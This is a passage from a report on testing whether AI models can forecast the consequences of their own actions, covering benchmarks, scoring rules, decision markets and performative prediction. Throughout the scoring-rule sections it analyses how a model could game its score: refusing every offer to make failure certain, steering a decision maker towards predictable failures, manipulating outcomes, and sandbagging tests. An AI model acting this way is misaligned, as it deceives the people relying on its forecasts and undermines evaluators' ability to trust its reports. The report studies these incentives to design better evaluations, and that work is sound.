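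Sonnet 5 did use the information. When Koyun swapped the two groups, Sonnet 5's prediction changed sign in 86% of cases. The figure of 0.20 could be too low, because the rest of a trial's description often gives the treatment away. A language model could name the type of drug 45% of the time from descriptions meant to hide it. On the other hand, Sonnet 5 may have seen some of the results in training. The only check that ruled this out used Llama on 217 comparisons. Llama's interventional skill was 0.01, with an interval from −0.10 to 0.12, which is too imprecise to be conclusive.

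Models also forecast familiar interventions much better than new ones. *WhatIf-Bench* (Ashok, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) tests models on simulated data centres, power grids, road traffic and water networks. A model sees how a quantity responded to earlier changes in certain settings, then forecasts its response to one more change. When that change repeated an earlier one, the models removed between 48% and 85% of a simple baseline's error. When it took the settings beyond their earlier range, the figures fell to between −7% and 50%.

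Models forecast new changes better when they had seen more past ones, but large differences between models remained. An evaluator who asked only about common actions would therefore overestimate how well a model could plan unusual ones.

### Misjudging what leaders will do

Researchers can learn something about a model's strategic skill from passive questions about politics if they examine its reasoning as well as its score. *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* (Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) does this with Bench to the Future 2, a set of 1,417 questions about events in late 2025. The agents search a frozen collection of about 15 million web documents from before the events, so researchers can rerun the agents without waiting for new outcomes.

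The best agent built on a single frontier model used Claude Opus 4.6 and had a Brier score of 0.131. Expert human forecasters reviewed 130 of its forecasts, chosen because they were its least accurate or furthest behind those of a stronger system the researchers had built. The experts thought most were good but found significant strategic errors in 24. Some were general forecasting mistakes, such as relying on past frequencies after circumstances had changed. Most of the others came from misjudging leaders' incentives or whether leaders would do what they had said.

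One question was whether Nigeria's university staff union would begin a new national strike of at least a week before the end of 2025. The union was already holding a two-week warning strike, and its president had said the next phase "will be total and there will be no going back". The agent gave a 72% chance. It had read that the union would meet before deciding, but left this out of its final reasoning. The stronger system gave 30%, partly because negotiations were making progress and the union usually gave the government some time after a warning strike. The union suspended the strike and later signed an agreement.

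The other example concerned a Brazilian environmental bill that had been stuck in parliament for months. The agent gave it a 30% chance of passing the lower house by the end of the year, mainly because of the delays. Its forecast did not account for the COP30 climate summit, which Brazil was about to host and which gave the government a strong reason to want the bill passed. The stronger system accounted for the summit and gave 70%. The house approved the bill 12 days before the summit.

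A strategist needs to make the same judgments. Someone deciding whether to offer the union more money has to know whether its threat is a bluff. So passive questions can test part of what a strategist needs. The agent's mistakes suggest that it would also have trouble predicting how the union would respond to an offer, but nobody asked it to predict that. The 24 errors also don't show how often the agent misjudges people in general, because the experts looked mainly at its worst forecasts and many of the questions were about politics.

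Liptay and colleagues suggest adding conditional questions to a future version, because they would be harder and more useful for making decisions. FutureSearch, the company behind the benchmark, has since released a third edition, which it says has 2,015 yes-or-no questions and 371 numerical ones.

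## What would a test of a model's forecasts about its own actions consist of?

The simplest test would be to give an agent a few options, ask it what each would lead to, and then have it carry one out. All the numbers in the example below are invented.

### One sale from start to finish

An AI agent is selling a second-hand desk for a client who won't take less than $180. A buyer has asked whether the desk is still available and mentioned that he is moving house on Saturday. The agent can open at $200, $240 or $280.

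1. The evaluator asks for the chance of a deal within 48 hours if the agent opens at each price and then bargains as it normally would. The agent gives 75%, 60% and 30%.
2. The evaluator locks these figures and draws lots, which pick $240.
3. The agent opens at $240. The buyer offers $205, and after four more messages they agree on $225.
4. The evaluator records a deal and scores the forecast for $240 as (0.60 − 1)² = 0.16.

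The other two forecasts never resolve. One sale is also far too little evidence to judge the agent, so the evaluator repeats the procedure with hundreds of buyers and averages the scores.

### Design choices

If the agent chose the price itself, it would mostly choose its favourite, and the evaluator would learn little about how well it judges the others. Different models would also choose different prices, so their scores would cover different questions. *RehearsalBench* (Siddiqui and Perera, 2026) avoids this by splitting its test in two. A model first acts as the manager of a simulated bank's call centre, chooses a plan and forecasts its results. Then, in a fresh conversation, every model forecasts the effects of the same list of changes, such as adding an AI voice agent. Only the forecasts for the shared list count towards the ranking, which makes the models comparable but leaves out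 the plans they chose. Choosing the price at random is a compromise, because the agent still carries out the action.

An opening price doesn't settle whether the desk sells, because the agent may later give ground or hold firm. If a is the opening price and b is the way the agent bargains afterwards, then

P(deal | do(a)) = Σ P(b | do(a)) × P(deal | do(a), b)

Suppose an agent selling an item opens at $280, and buyers then agree 40% of the time if it lowers its price and 10% of the time if it doesn't. If the agent lowers its price in two-thirds of sales, regardless of the buyer, the chance of a deal is 30%. Someone who knew buyers equally well but thought the agent always lowered its price would forecast 40%. The agent's forecast therefore depends on its knowledge of both buyers and itself. An evaluator can isolate its knowledge of buyers by letting a fixed program take over after the opening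 message, so that every model forecasts the same thing.

Under the 48-hour limit, a buyer who says yes on the third day counts as no deal. A longer limit would catch slow decisions, but it would also leave more time for events unrelated to the price to affect the result, such as a friend giving the buyer a desk. Agents can also drop out of a long test. *CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) has agents run a simulated software company for up to 500 days and asks them every week how much cash it will have four weeks later. It compares the models' errors over the first four weeks only, while most of the companies are still solvent. A comparison of later weeks would leave out the agents that had gone bankrupt, which may be the worst forecasters.

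An agent that wants a good Brier score can get a perfect one by forecasting 0% for every price and then refusing every offer, even if its forecasts are locked. To prevent this, the evaluator could have the agent bargain in a fresh conversation, without its forecasts, and reward it only for the money it makes. The agent also has to take the action its forecast was about. In a planning experiment in *CivWorldBench*, an agent gets up to three rounds of forecasts before it adopts a plan. If it revises the plan after the last round, the researchers don't apply the forecast to the new version.

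Showing the agent its earlier forecasts and their results would let it correct its overconfidence, but the score would then partly measure learning. Memory can also cause overconfidence. In *FutureSim* (Goel, Chandak and colleagues, 2026), agents updated forecasts of world events over three simulated months, and some made overconfident mistakes because they treated their own earlier notes as established facts. Starting each sale without memory is simpler, and a second series with memory would show how much the agent learns.

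The agent might also rehearse by having a copy of itself bargain with an imitation buyer before it gives its forecasts. Chan, in *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour*, proposes a related test in which AI developers predict how their model will do on evaluations they haven't run. Chan would stop them from running the evaluations first, because the aim is to measure their understanding. For a test of dangerous capability, though, it makes sense to report scores with and without rehearsal, since a fraudster could rehearse too.

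### What to compare the score with

Suppose that in past sales with randomly drawn prices, 70% of buyers agreed after an opening of $200, 55% after $240 and 40% after $280. Three simple forecasts would then have these expected scores:

| Forecast | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|
| 50% every time | 0.2500 |
| 55% every time | 0.2475 |
| 70%, 55% or 40%, depending on the price | 0.2325 |

The agent has to score below 0.2325 to show that it knows something beyond the past results. That may be difficult, because models tend to overestimate their own success. In *OWE-Bench* (2026), an engineering benchmark, every model overestimated its own hidden scores, by 13 to 40 points on average.

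A base rate near 0% or 100% also leaves little to forecast. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), language models bargaining with each other appear to have reached agreement 98% to 99% of the time. If the true rate is 98.5%, a forecaster who always says 98.5% scores about 0.015, only 0.015 worse than a perfect forecaster. A better question would be whether the desk sells for at least $230.

The evaluator can also get the agent's passive forecast for the same sale by asking, before naming any prices, how likely the desk is to sell. If the agent knows that the lots pick each price equally often, it should say 55%, the average of its three forecasts. If the agent's forecasts for the chosen price score no better than its passive ones across many sales, the agent may be able to tell eager buyers from reluctant ones, but it hasn't shown that it knows how the price affects the chance of a sale.

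Ning, Li and Kong (2026), in *SearchHorizonBench*, separate these two skills. They save the state of a question-answering agent and ask a forecaster for the chance of a correct answer if the agent answers now, and if it can search the web first. They then run both options from the saved state. The expected Brier score, averaged over the two forecasts, is

(ℓ − ℓ*)² + ¼(f − Δ)² + V

Here ℓ is the average of the two forecasts, and ℓ* is the average of the two true probabilities. f is the predicted gain from searching, Δ is the true gain, and V is the part that comes from chance. The factor of ¼ helps explain why ignoring the effect of an apology barely changed the Brier score in the office example.

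The forecaster, which couldn't reason before answering, scored 0.2374 (lower is better), worse than the 0.2145 from always giving the average past success rate for each option. A statistical correction based on 120 earlier questions improved the forecasts' score to 0.1797, but 99.9% of their lead over the past averages came from better estimates of how hard each question was. The true gain from searching varied widely, with a standard deviation of 21 points, and the corrected forecasts explained essentially none of that variation.

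Human forecasters could see the same advert, message and prices as the agent. They should also see some of its past negotiations, or they might lose only because they don't know how it bargains. Chan suggests a lower bar for developers, which is to do at least as well as a control group that knows only basic facts about the model, such as its size. If developers did worse than that group, it would suggest that they understand the model poorly.

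### Cross-prediction

An evaluator can also ask a different model to forecast the same actions by the same agent. If that model is just as accurate, the agent probably isn't relying on any special knowledge of itself.

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, used this comparison to test whether models can introspect. Their models predicted features of their own answers to a prompt, such as the second character or whether a number would be even, rather than what the answers would cause. The models couldn't write out any reasoning first. The researchers trained each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour. They then trained a second model on the same number of examples of the first model's behaviour and tested both on new sets of prompts:

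| Target | Target's own accuracy | Other model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama) |

Each model predicted itself better than the other did, so the gap can't come just from one model being stronger. More data didn't close the gap, since GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama levelled off at 35.2% after about 10,000 examples. Binder and colleagues also changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers. On prompts where its behaviour had changed, the retrained model's predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time.

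The advantage disappeared on tasks that look more like bargaining. Even after training, the models did no better than guessing the most common answer when the response was long, such as predicting the sentiment of a film review they would write. Llama predicted with 74.5% accuracy whether it would change its answer under pressure from the user, but GPT-4o predicted this about Llama with 76.5% accuracy. If a model acting as a seller can't predict when it will give in to a buyer, it has no special advantage in forecasting its own sales.

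Later studies disagree about how much models know about themselves. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) compared 12 models' predictions with their measured behaviour on nine evaluations. When a model saw the exact test items, its predictions about itself had an average correlation of 0.24 with what it did. The correlation was slightly higher, at 0.28, for its predictions about "capable AI agents in general", and 0.35 for the average of other models' predictions about themselves. Training a model on its own record helped only narrowly. It also changed the model's behaviour, so the model's predictions partly described how it had behaved before the training.

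*Would this change your answer?* (2026) repeated the cross-prediction design with two small models and found that training a model on the other's behaviour worked as well as training it on its own. By contrast, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanations of its answers helped predict its behaviour more than other models' explanations did, even when the other models were stronger. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) describes an experiment in which models learned to make choices using random weights, such as how much one feature of a product matters. The weights they reported correlated at about 0.5 with the weights they used, but the training may have taught them facts about their preferences rather than how to observe themselves. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview, calls the evidence mixed.

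The agent could still be dangerous if another model forecast the sales equally well, because an agent that can predict how buyers will behave can use those predictions to plan, even if it has no special information about itself. But developers could then use a separate model to forecast what the agent's actions are likely to cause, instead of relying on the agent's own account.

### How many sales the test needs

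To compare two forecasters on the same sales, the evaluator subtracts one Brier score from the other for each sale and averages the differences. The number of sales needed for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference d, at the 5% significance level, is about

n = ((1.96 + 0.84) × s / d)²

where s is the standard deviation of the differences. If s is 0.2 and d is 0.02, n is 28² = 784.

The cost of using human buyers depends on how long each sale takes. In *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), people bargaining over a price took between five and six turns on average. If a sale takes 10 minutes, including instructions, and buyers earn $15 an hour, 784 sales take about 131 hours and cost about $1,960. Recruitment fees and bonuses that give buyers a reason to bargain seriously would add to this. Halving d to 0.01 quadruples these figures, to 3,136 sales and $7,840. An AI company could easily afford either,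 so the bigger obstacles are waiting for slow outcomes and the ethics of testing threats or fraud on people.

The figure of 784 applies when both forecasters predict the same sales. If two agents each sell their own desks, their scores can't be paired. With a standard deviation of 0.2 for each agent's scores, each agent then needs 1,568 sales, or 3,136 in total. The evaluator also has to run new sales for each new agent, because the agent's bargaining affects the results.

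Small effects take much larger samples to detect. The 0.0006 advantage from knowing what an apology adds would take around 12,500 disputes, even though s is only about 0.025 in that case.

Simulations make large samples cheaper. Siddiqui and Perera's main evaluation had 280 runs of 40 to 90 minutes each and cost $1,202 in model access. Ning and colleagues can also repeat each option from the same saved state, which reduces noise. They calculate that about 333 questions are enough to detect a difference of 0.01 in their measure of how badly a forecaster misjudges the gain from searching.

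### Tests that already ask for forecasts first

*RehearsalBench* comes closest to the desk test in a business setting. In one run, GPT-6 Astra found that 15,957 weekday calls had arrived between 9 p.m. and midnight, when nobody was on duty, and moved staff hours to the evening. It forecast that 11.0% of callers would hang up before getting an answer and that the average wait would be 40 seconds. The simulation produced 10.6% and 38 seconds. The leading models' forecasts of the hang-up rate under their own plans were within 0.3 percentage points of the simulated rate, compared with 2.2 points for Claude Haiku 5.5. However, these are forecasts of levels, and a model can get a level nearly right by starting from the current figure in the reports.

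On the shared list of changes, where Siddiqui and Perera score forecasts of the effects themselves, the nine ranked models scored 53% to 77% better than a baseline that always predicts no effect. That baseline is weak because it allows no margin for error, and the penalty for a miss is ten times the size of the miss. If a change adds 2 seconds to the wait, the baseline's penalty is 20. A forecast of "between −2 and +2" has a penalty of only 4, so it beats the baseline by 80% without predicting the direction of the effect.

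The models usually got the direction right, but they overstated some effects. They expected an AI voice agent to raise the share of customers who call again by about half a percentage point, but the simulated increase was 0.10 points. The simulated figure rests on assumptions about what voice agents do, so the models' error for real call centres may be smaller. Most of the models beat the baseline in a separate test on 33 real changes at organisations, where the baseline also predicted no effect but allowed for normal variation.

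In the early weeks of *CEO-Bench*, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 forecast their company's cash much more accurately than three models that ran the company badly. But each forecast covers everything the agent will do over the next four weeks, and the agent doesn't forecast what would happen if it acted differently. An agent that stops spending also makes its cash easier to predict.

Negotiation agents sometimes state beliefs that an evaluator can score. In *Distilling Bayesian Belief States into Language Models for Auditable Negotiation* (2026), the agent assigns a probability to each of six possible orderings of the other side's priorities and updates these probabilities during the conversation. The agent is estimating a hidden fact that would help it choose an offer, rather than forecasting what an offer will achieve.

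In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), three models played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Before each move, a model predicted its rival's next action on a scale from −95 (complete surrender) to 1,000 (all-out nuclear war). The average error was 85 points for Claude Sonnet 4, 97 for GPT-5.2 and 149 for Gemini 3 Flash. Judging these errors requires a baseline, such as the error from assuming that the rival repeats its last move. The predictions also don't test whether a model can forecast the effects of its own move, because both players move at the same time and the rival can't respond to that move until the next turn. A test of this could ask each model what its rival would do on the following turn after each move it is considering.

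## How can a forecast be scored when it influences which action is taken?

In the desk test, the evaluator picks the opening price at random, so the agent's forecasts don't influence which price it has to use. But someone who wants advice would normally ask for a forecast for each option and choose the option that looks best, and the Brier score can then reward lying.

Suppose the negotiator can either offer mediation, which leads to a settlement 50% of the time, or threaten to sue, which leads to one 10% of the time. Only her adviser, a person or an AI model, knows these figures. The adviser forecasts the chance of a settlement under each option, and she takes the option with the higher forecast. The other forecast can't be scored because she never tries that option, so the adviser's pay depends on the Brier score (lower is better) of the forecast for the option she takes.

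| Forecast for mediation | Forecast for threat | What she does | Chance of settling | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | Mediation | 50% | 0.25 |
| 0% | 10% | Threat | 10% | 0.09 |
| 50% | 51% | Threat | 10% | 0.26 |

The adviser scores best with the second pair of forecasts, because the one for the threat is exactly right and nobody tests the false one for mediation. Exaggerating the threat's chances, as in the third pair, doesn't help the adviser, because she would then make the threat and test the exaggerated forecast.

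The lie pays because an honest forecast of p has an expected Brier score of p(1 − p), which is worst at 50% and approaches 0 as the outcome becomes certain. If the better option works with probability p and the worse one with probability q, steering her to the worse one improves the adviser's score by

p(1 − p) − q(1 − q) = (p − q)(1 − p − q)

This is positive whenever the two chances add up to less than 100%. An adviser choosing between two options that usually fail therefore always has an incentive to recommend the one more likely to fail. If both options usually work, the better one is also more predictable, so the adviser has no incentive to recommend the worse one.

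### Forecasts for actions that nobody takes

Othman and Sandholm (2010) proved that changing the scoring rule can't solve this problem in general. Hudson (2024) explains in *Joint Scoring Rules* that if a decision maker has a single adviser and always takes the option that looks best, no symmetric scoring rule can guarantee both that she gets honest forecasts and that she takes the best option. A symmetric rule treats all outcomes alike. The Brier score is symmetric because it doesn't depend on whether settling is good or bad.

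Boeken and colleagues distinguish two ways a set of forecasts can be right. It is observationally correct if it is right about every action that the decision maker might take after seeing it, and counterfactually correct if it is right about all the others. The lying adviser's forecasts are observationally correct but counterfactually wrong. Boeken and colleagues also generalise a result from Othman and Sandholm, showing that if the decision maker always takes the action that looks best, no proper scoring rule can give the adviser a positive reason to be right about the other actions, and at best the adviser gains nothing by lying about them.

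Boeken and colleagues prove their own impossibility result for decision makers who may use the forecasts in any way at all. No ordinary scoring rule, such as the Brier score, rules out false forecasts about the chosen action for every possible decision process, even if every action always has some chance of being chosen. For example, suppose the negotiator likes threats and makes one whenever the adviser puts its chance of working at 15% or more, and the true chance is 10%. If the adviser honestly says 10%, she mediates, and the expected score is 0.25. If the adviser says 15% instead, she makes the threat, and the expected score improves to 0.09 + 0.05² = 0.0925.

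### Choosing at random

Random choice does work if the score also takes the probabilities of the choice into account. Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014), in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, show that advisers have a strict incentive to be honest about every action only if each action has some chance of being chosen. The score then has to be divided by that chance. Wang and Pfeiffer (2021), in *Securities Based Decision Markets*, give a simple formula, which for the Brier score amounts to

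score = (f − y)² / φ

where f is the forecast for the chosen action, y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and φ is the probability with which the decision maker chose that action. An action with a probability of φ counts 1/φ times as much when it comes up, so on average every action counts equally. The adviser can't improve the expected score by changing the probabilities.

Suppose the negotiator takes the option with the higher forecast 95% of the time and the other one 5% of the time. The expected scores are:

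| Forecasts for mediation and threat | Ordinary Brier score | Divided by φ |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 10% (honest) | 0.24 | 0.34 |
| 0% and 10% | 0.11 | 0.59 |

The adviser still gains by lying under the ordinary score, but the weighted score deters the lie by penalizing the adviser heavily on the few occasions when the decision-maker tries mediation anyway.

She pays for this honesty by sometimes taking the worse option, and the scores also become much noisier. An action with a 5% chance gets a weight of 20, so a single surprise can dominate the adviser's record. This is what happens with an honest adviser:

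| Chance that she threatens | Weight on the threat | Share of disputes settled | Standard deviation of the score | Disputes needed for a standard error of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 30% | 0.38 | about 60 |
| 5% | 20 | 48% | 1.12 | about 500 |
| 1% | 100 | 49.6% | 2.55 | about 2,600 |

If she rarely makes the threat, she loses few settlements but needs far more disputes to judge the adviser.

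Hudson adds that people often can't commit to taking a very bad action at random, and may not know the exact probabilities with which they choose. Both problems are serious for tests of dangerous capabilities. For example, to score a forecast about blackmailing an official this way, someone must be willing to send the letter if that action is randomly selected.

*Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) offers a way to avoid the lottery. The adviser forecasts a proxy, something related to the result that people can observe whichever action the decision maker takes. For example, the negotiator could ask a panel of lawyers how they would respond to mediation and to a threat, and score the adviser's forecasts of their answers. She could then always take the option that looks best. But the adviser would only have a reason to predict the panel's answers,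 so the forecasts would be no better a guide to how the other side would respond than the panel is.

### Paying the adviser for results

Oesterheld and Conitzer (2020) proposed rewarding the adviser in proportion to how well things turn out for the decision maker. If the adviser gets 1 point for a settlement and nothing otherwise, steering the decision maker towards the threat lowers the adviser's expected reward from 0.5 to 0.1.

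This reward gives the adviser a reason to point her to the best option, but not to state its chances correctly. Forecasts of 90% for mediation and 20% for a threat would also lead her to mediate and earn 0.5. Boeken and colleagues fix this by adding a small proper score:

reward = U + Δ × S

U is the value of the result to the decision maker and S is a proper score between 0 and 1, such as 1 minus the Brier score. Δ has to be smaller than the difference in expected value between any two actions, which is 0.4 in this case. With Δ = 0.3, the expected rewards are:

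| Forecasts for mediation and threat | What she does | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 10% (honest) | Mediation | 0.725 |
| 90% and 10% | Mediation | 0.677 |
| 0% and 10% | Threat | 0.373 |

If Δ were 3, the reward for accuracy would outweigh the reward for a settlement, and the adviser would again do better by steering her to the threat.

For a goal that is either met or not, a simpler version doesn't require knowing the difference between the actions. The adviser gets 1 point for a success and 0 for a failure, minus the Brier score in either case. The expected reward for an honest forecast of p is p − p(1 − p) = p², which is higher for the option that is more likely to succeed.

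The drawback is that the decision maker has to say exactly what she wants. If the adviser gets a point for any settlement, it gets the same point for one that ruins her company. Hudson notes that people generally find it hard to specify their goals, and that this method can also fail if the outcome changes what the decision maker wants or her ability to report it honestly. The method also gives the adviser a stake in what happens, which the Scientist AI design tries to avoid.

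A decision maker who doesn't need the probabilities can ask for a recommendation instead. Chen and colleagues show that for many kinds of preferences, including maximising expected value, she can pay a single expert so that the expert does best by recommending her favourite action. She doesn't need a lottery, but she learns nothing about how well the expert can forecast.

### Two advisers in competition

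Hudson's solution is to ask at least two advisers and score each one relative to the others. With two advisers and the Brier score, the formula is

adviser 1's score = (adviser 2's Brier score) − (adviser 1's Brier score)

A higher score is now better, and the two advisers' scores always add up to zero. If an action is easy to predict, both advisers benefit equally, so the advantage cancels out.

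The decision maker also needs a rule for disagreements. One that works is to believe the more optimistic forecast for each action. If both advisers say 10% for the threat, the results depend on what they say about mediation:

| Adviser 1 on mediation | Adviser 2 on mediation | What she does | Adviser 1's expected score | Adviser 2's expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | Mediation | 0 | 0 |
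| 0% | 50% | Mediation | −0.25 | +0.25 |
| 0% | 0% | Threat | 0 | 0 |

The shared lie in the last row isn't stable, because either adviser can gain 0.25 by switching to the truth. In an equilibrium, no adviser can gain by changing their forecasts while the others keep theirs. Hudson proves that in every equilibrium, the decision maker takes her best option and the forecasts for it are honest. Among symmetric scoring rules, only zero-sum ones like this can achieve that, so an AI developer is unlikely to create the right incentives by accident.

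The proof assumes that all the advisers know the true probabilities. If they don't, the rule can fail. Suppose a project has a one-in-three chance of success. One adviser knows this, but the other believes the chance is two in three. Both know that an alternative project has a 40% chance. The decision maker will choose the worse project if they believe the optimist, or if they average the two forecasts, which gives 50%. The mistaken adviser loses points, but only after the decision.

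The forecasts for the options the decision maker doesn't take may still be wrong. Hudson shows that a lottery can fix this and that, unlike Chen and colleagues' lottery, it can leave out actions the decision maker would never be willing to take.

Hudson tested the method by training small neural networks in an artificial environment with eight actions and eight possible outcomes. Training rewarded accuracy and accounted for each forecast's effect on the choice of action. Models trained without competition became more accurate about the actions the decision maker took, but their accuracy across all actions fell after an early improvement, and the decision maker's results stopped improving. With competition, both kinds of accuracy improved, as did the decision maker's results. Competition also reduced manipulation in models that had already learned it. These findings are encouraging, but the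 environment is far simpler than any real decision, and the experiments didn't involve language models.

### Advisers who care about the decision

These remedies assume that the adviser cares only about the score. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) considers an adviser who also cares which action is taken. In its example, a mayor will hold a ceremony in the park unless rain is likely, in which case she will rent a banquet hall. The weather forecaster is related to the hall's owner and so has a reason to exaggerate the chance of rain. If renting the hall is worth $100 to the forecaster, the mayor can remove this incentive by paying according to a proper score and deducting $100 whenever she rents it.

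This works only if she knows about the $100. *Belief Elicitation from Agents with Competing Incentives* (Wüthrich, York and Parkes, 2023) proves that if advisers have outside interests of unknown direction and size, no payment scheme with a limited budget can rule out manipulation entirely. The possible effect of the manipulation grows in proportion to those interests and shrinks as the budget rises. In both studies, the decision doesn't affect the event being forecast, so advice about the consequences of actions has this problem in addition to the earlier one. If an AI model preferred some decisions to others, its developers might not know by how much, in which case they couldn't work out the right deduction.

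### Do decision markets give causal answers?

A decision market is a set of prediction markets, one for each option, whose prices guide the choice. Chen and colleagues credit the idea to Hanson (1999), who suggested cancelling all trades on the options the decision maker rejects. They show that these markets can also reward lies. For example, a company is choosing between solar and wind energy, and the market puts the chance of a profit at 2/3 for solar and 2/5 for wind. The last trader agrees about wind but knows the chance for solar is only 1/3.

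If she corrects only the solar forecast, the company will choose wind, the solar trades will be void, and she will earn nothing. But if she also claims that wind has no chance, the company will choose solar. She gets an expected reward of 2/9 for her correction and loses nothing on the lie about wind, because the wind trades are void. The company's chance of a profit falls from 40% to 33%. The market pays her for improving on earlier forecasts, so she has an incentive to steer the company towards the option she knows more about than the other traders do, which may not be the most predictable one.

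Even if every trader is honest, the prices may be only observational conditionals, as Dynomight and other critics argue. Whether the critics are right depends on how and when the decision is made. Suppose a company can either repair an old factory, which gives a 60% chance of making a profit, or build a new one. The new factory has a 90% chance of making a profit if parliament approves a subsidy in May and a 10% chance if it doesn't. There is a 50% chance that parliament approves it. The board will decide in June and will build only if the subsidy passes.

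In April, $0.90 is the correct price for a contract that pays $1 if the new factory makes a profit and is refunded if the company doesn't build it, because the company will build only if it gets the subsidy. But if the board started building in April because of that price, it would have only a 50% chance of a profit, which is worse than repairing the old factory.

A supporter of Hanson's proposal can reply that the board should wait and act only on the final prices. By June, the price for the new factory will be either $0.90 or $0.10, and either price would be a correct estimate of what building would achieve. This reply works if the decision depends only on the final prices. If the board also uses information that traders don't have, the problem returns, as it did with the negotiators who apologised mainly in easy disputes.

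A lottery can make even the April price causal, but again only with the right weights. Suppose the board takes its preferred option 95% of the time and the other one 5% of the time. The contract with a refund is then worth $0.86 in April, hardly less than before. Wang and Pfeiffer describe a different contract, which has no refund and pays $1/φ for a success instead of $1. If the new factory makes a profit, it pays about $1.05 if the subsidy passed and $20 if it didn't. Its value in April is

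0.5 × 0.95 × 0.9 × (1/0.95) + 0.5 × 0.05 × 0.1 × (1/0.05) = 0.50

This is the chance of a profit if the board decided in April to build.

### When the forecaster can influence the outcome

So far, the forecasts have affected results only through the decision maker's choice. A published forecast can also make itself come true. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give the example of a newspaper's AI that forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers see the forecast and decide whether to withdraw their money. In the example, a published forecast of p leads to a run with probability

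p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

A forecast is honest in this setting if it is still right after publication. There are three such forecasts, 10%, 60% and 90%, and the expected Brier scores follow from the formula:

| Published forecast | Chance of a run after publication | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 8% | 0.078 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
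| 100% | 95% | 0.054 |

The honest forecasts of 10% and 90% score equally well, although the 90% forecast is much worse for the bank. The newspaper would get the best score by announcing that a run is certain, which is dishonest and close to the worst thing it could do.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild assumptions, the forecast with the best expected score is almost never an honest one, except possibly when it is at 0% or 100%. In their simulations, errors of more than 5 to 10 percentage points were common. For yes-or-no questions, they can design scoring rules that bring the best-scoring forecast as close to an honest one as they like, provided there is a known limit on how strongly the forecast affects the outcome. They prove that this is impossible for questions with three or more possible outcomes.

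Conditional forecasts avoid the problem if the forecast affects the outcome only through the stated action. The newspaper could forecast the chance of a bank run both with and without a central bank guarantee of deposits, but this wouldn't help much, because depositors would still react to the forecast itself.

A forecaster who carries out the action has even more influence. *Predicting Your Own Effort* (Bacon et al., 2012) studies a worker who tells a manager when a task is likely to be finished and then decides how hard to work on it. Wüthrich and colleagues, who summarise this research, also describe an employee who predicts that a software release will be late and then sabotages it. According to their summary, Shi and colleagues (2009) found that preventing such behaviour can cost up to n times as much when there are n forecasters.

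A forecaster that controls the outcome scores best by making it predictable, and failure is often the easiest outcome to guarantee. The desk seller does this by forecasting 0% and refusing every offer. Awarding one point for success and subtracting the Brier score removes this incentive. If an agent can finish a task 70% of the time when it tries and never when it doesn't, trying and forecasting 70% earns 0.7² = 0.49 on average, while doing nothing and forecasting 0% earns 0.

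That solution would work badly for tests of harmful skills. If the task is to talk an official into leaking a document, the point for success rewards the agent for getting the official to leak it. Training a model on such a score would teach it the skill that the test is supposed to detect.

### Measuring a model without training it

The impossibility results describe how a forecaster would act to get the best possible score. If evaluators only measure a model and never train it on the score, it may not be trying to maximize that score, and most of the remedies for dishonesty would be unnecessary. But how the evaluators choose actions still matters, because a model can get the same undeserved advantage from ignorance as from lying.

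Suppose two models advise the negotiator, and both report their actual estimates. The first correctly estimates that mediation works 50% of the time and threats 10%. The second gives the same estimate for threats but wrongly estimates that mediation never works. If she takes whichever action the model rates more likely to work, she chooses mediation with the first model and threats with the second. The first then scores 0.25 on average and the second 0.09, so the less accurate model looks much better. If she tosses a coin instead, the first averages 0.17 and the second 0.295, so the more accurate model correctly comes out ahead.

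The coin toss is enough because the forecasts no longer influence the choice. The evaluator doesn't need to weight the scores, even if one option is more likely than the other, as long as the probabilities are fixed in advance and are the same for every model. An evaluator usually doesn't mind which option comes up, so choosing at random is less of a drawback in a test than in real decisions, unless one of the options is harmful. In a simulation, the evaluator can try both options from the same starting point.

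If the models have to choose their own actions, the evaluator can at least remove the advantage of predictable ones. Boeken and colleagues estimate how far a forecast f is from the true probability by using n cases with the same action and the same forecast:

estimated error = (s − f)² − s(1 − s) / (n − 1)

where s is the share of those cases that succeeded. On average, this equals the squared gap between the forecast and the true probability. Both of the negotiator's advisers would then average 0 on the actions that they recommend. The less informed one would lose its false lead, but the test still wouldn't reveal its mistake about mediation. The method also needs at least two comparable cases for each action, which rules out one-off decisions.

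Hudson lists several ways a model could come to influence outcomes to improve its score, even if nobody deliberately trains it to. It might search through possible forecasts for the one with the best expected score, or learn to predict past events accurately and then pursue the same aim where its forecasts affect what happens. Competition between models could also favour those that steer events. For example, if a company tests 50 versions of a model on a benchmark where the forecasts decide the actions, and releases the one with the best score, it may select a version that steers users towards predictable failures.

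When developers do train on the score, the training method affects whether the model learns to forecast honestly or to manipulate the decision. Oesterheld and colleagues show that repeatedly retraining a model on the outcomes of its earlier forecasts leads to honest or nearly honest forecasts, if each round treats those outcomes as fixed. Hudson's models learned to manipulate because their training also took into account how each forecast affected the decision. Developers can also train on the weighted scores. In *Decision Market Based Learning for Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems*, Wang and Pfeiffer (2022) simulated agents that each had part of the relevant information and learned from such scores to make better decisions together.

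None of these scoring rules helps with a model that deliberately does badly in a test, since they all work by making honesty the way to get a good score.

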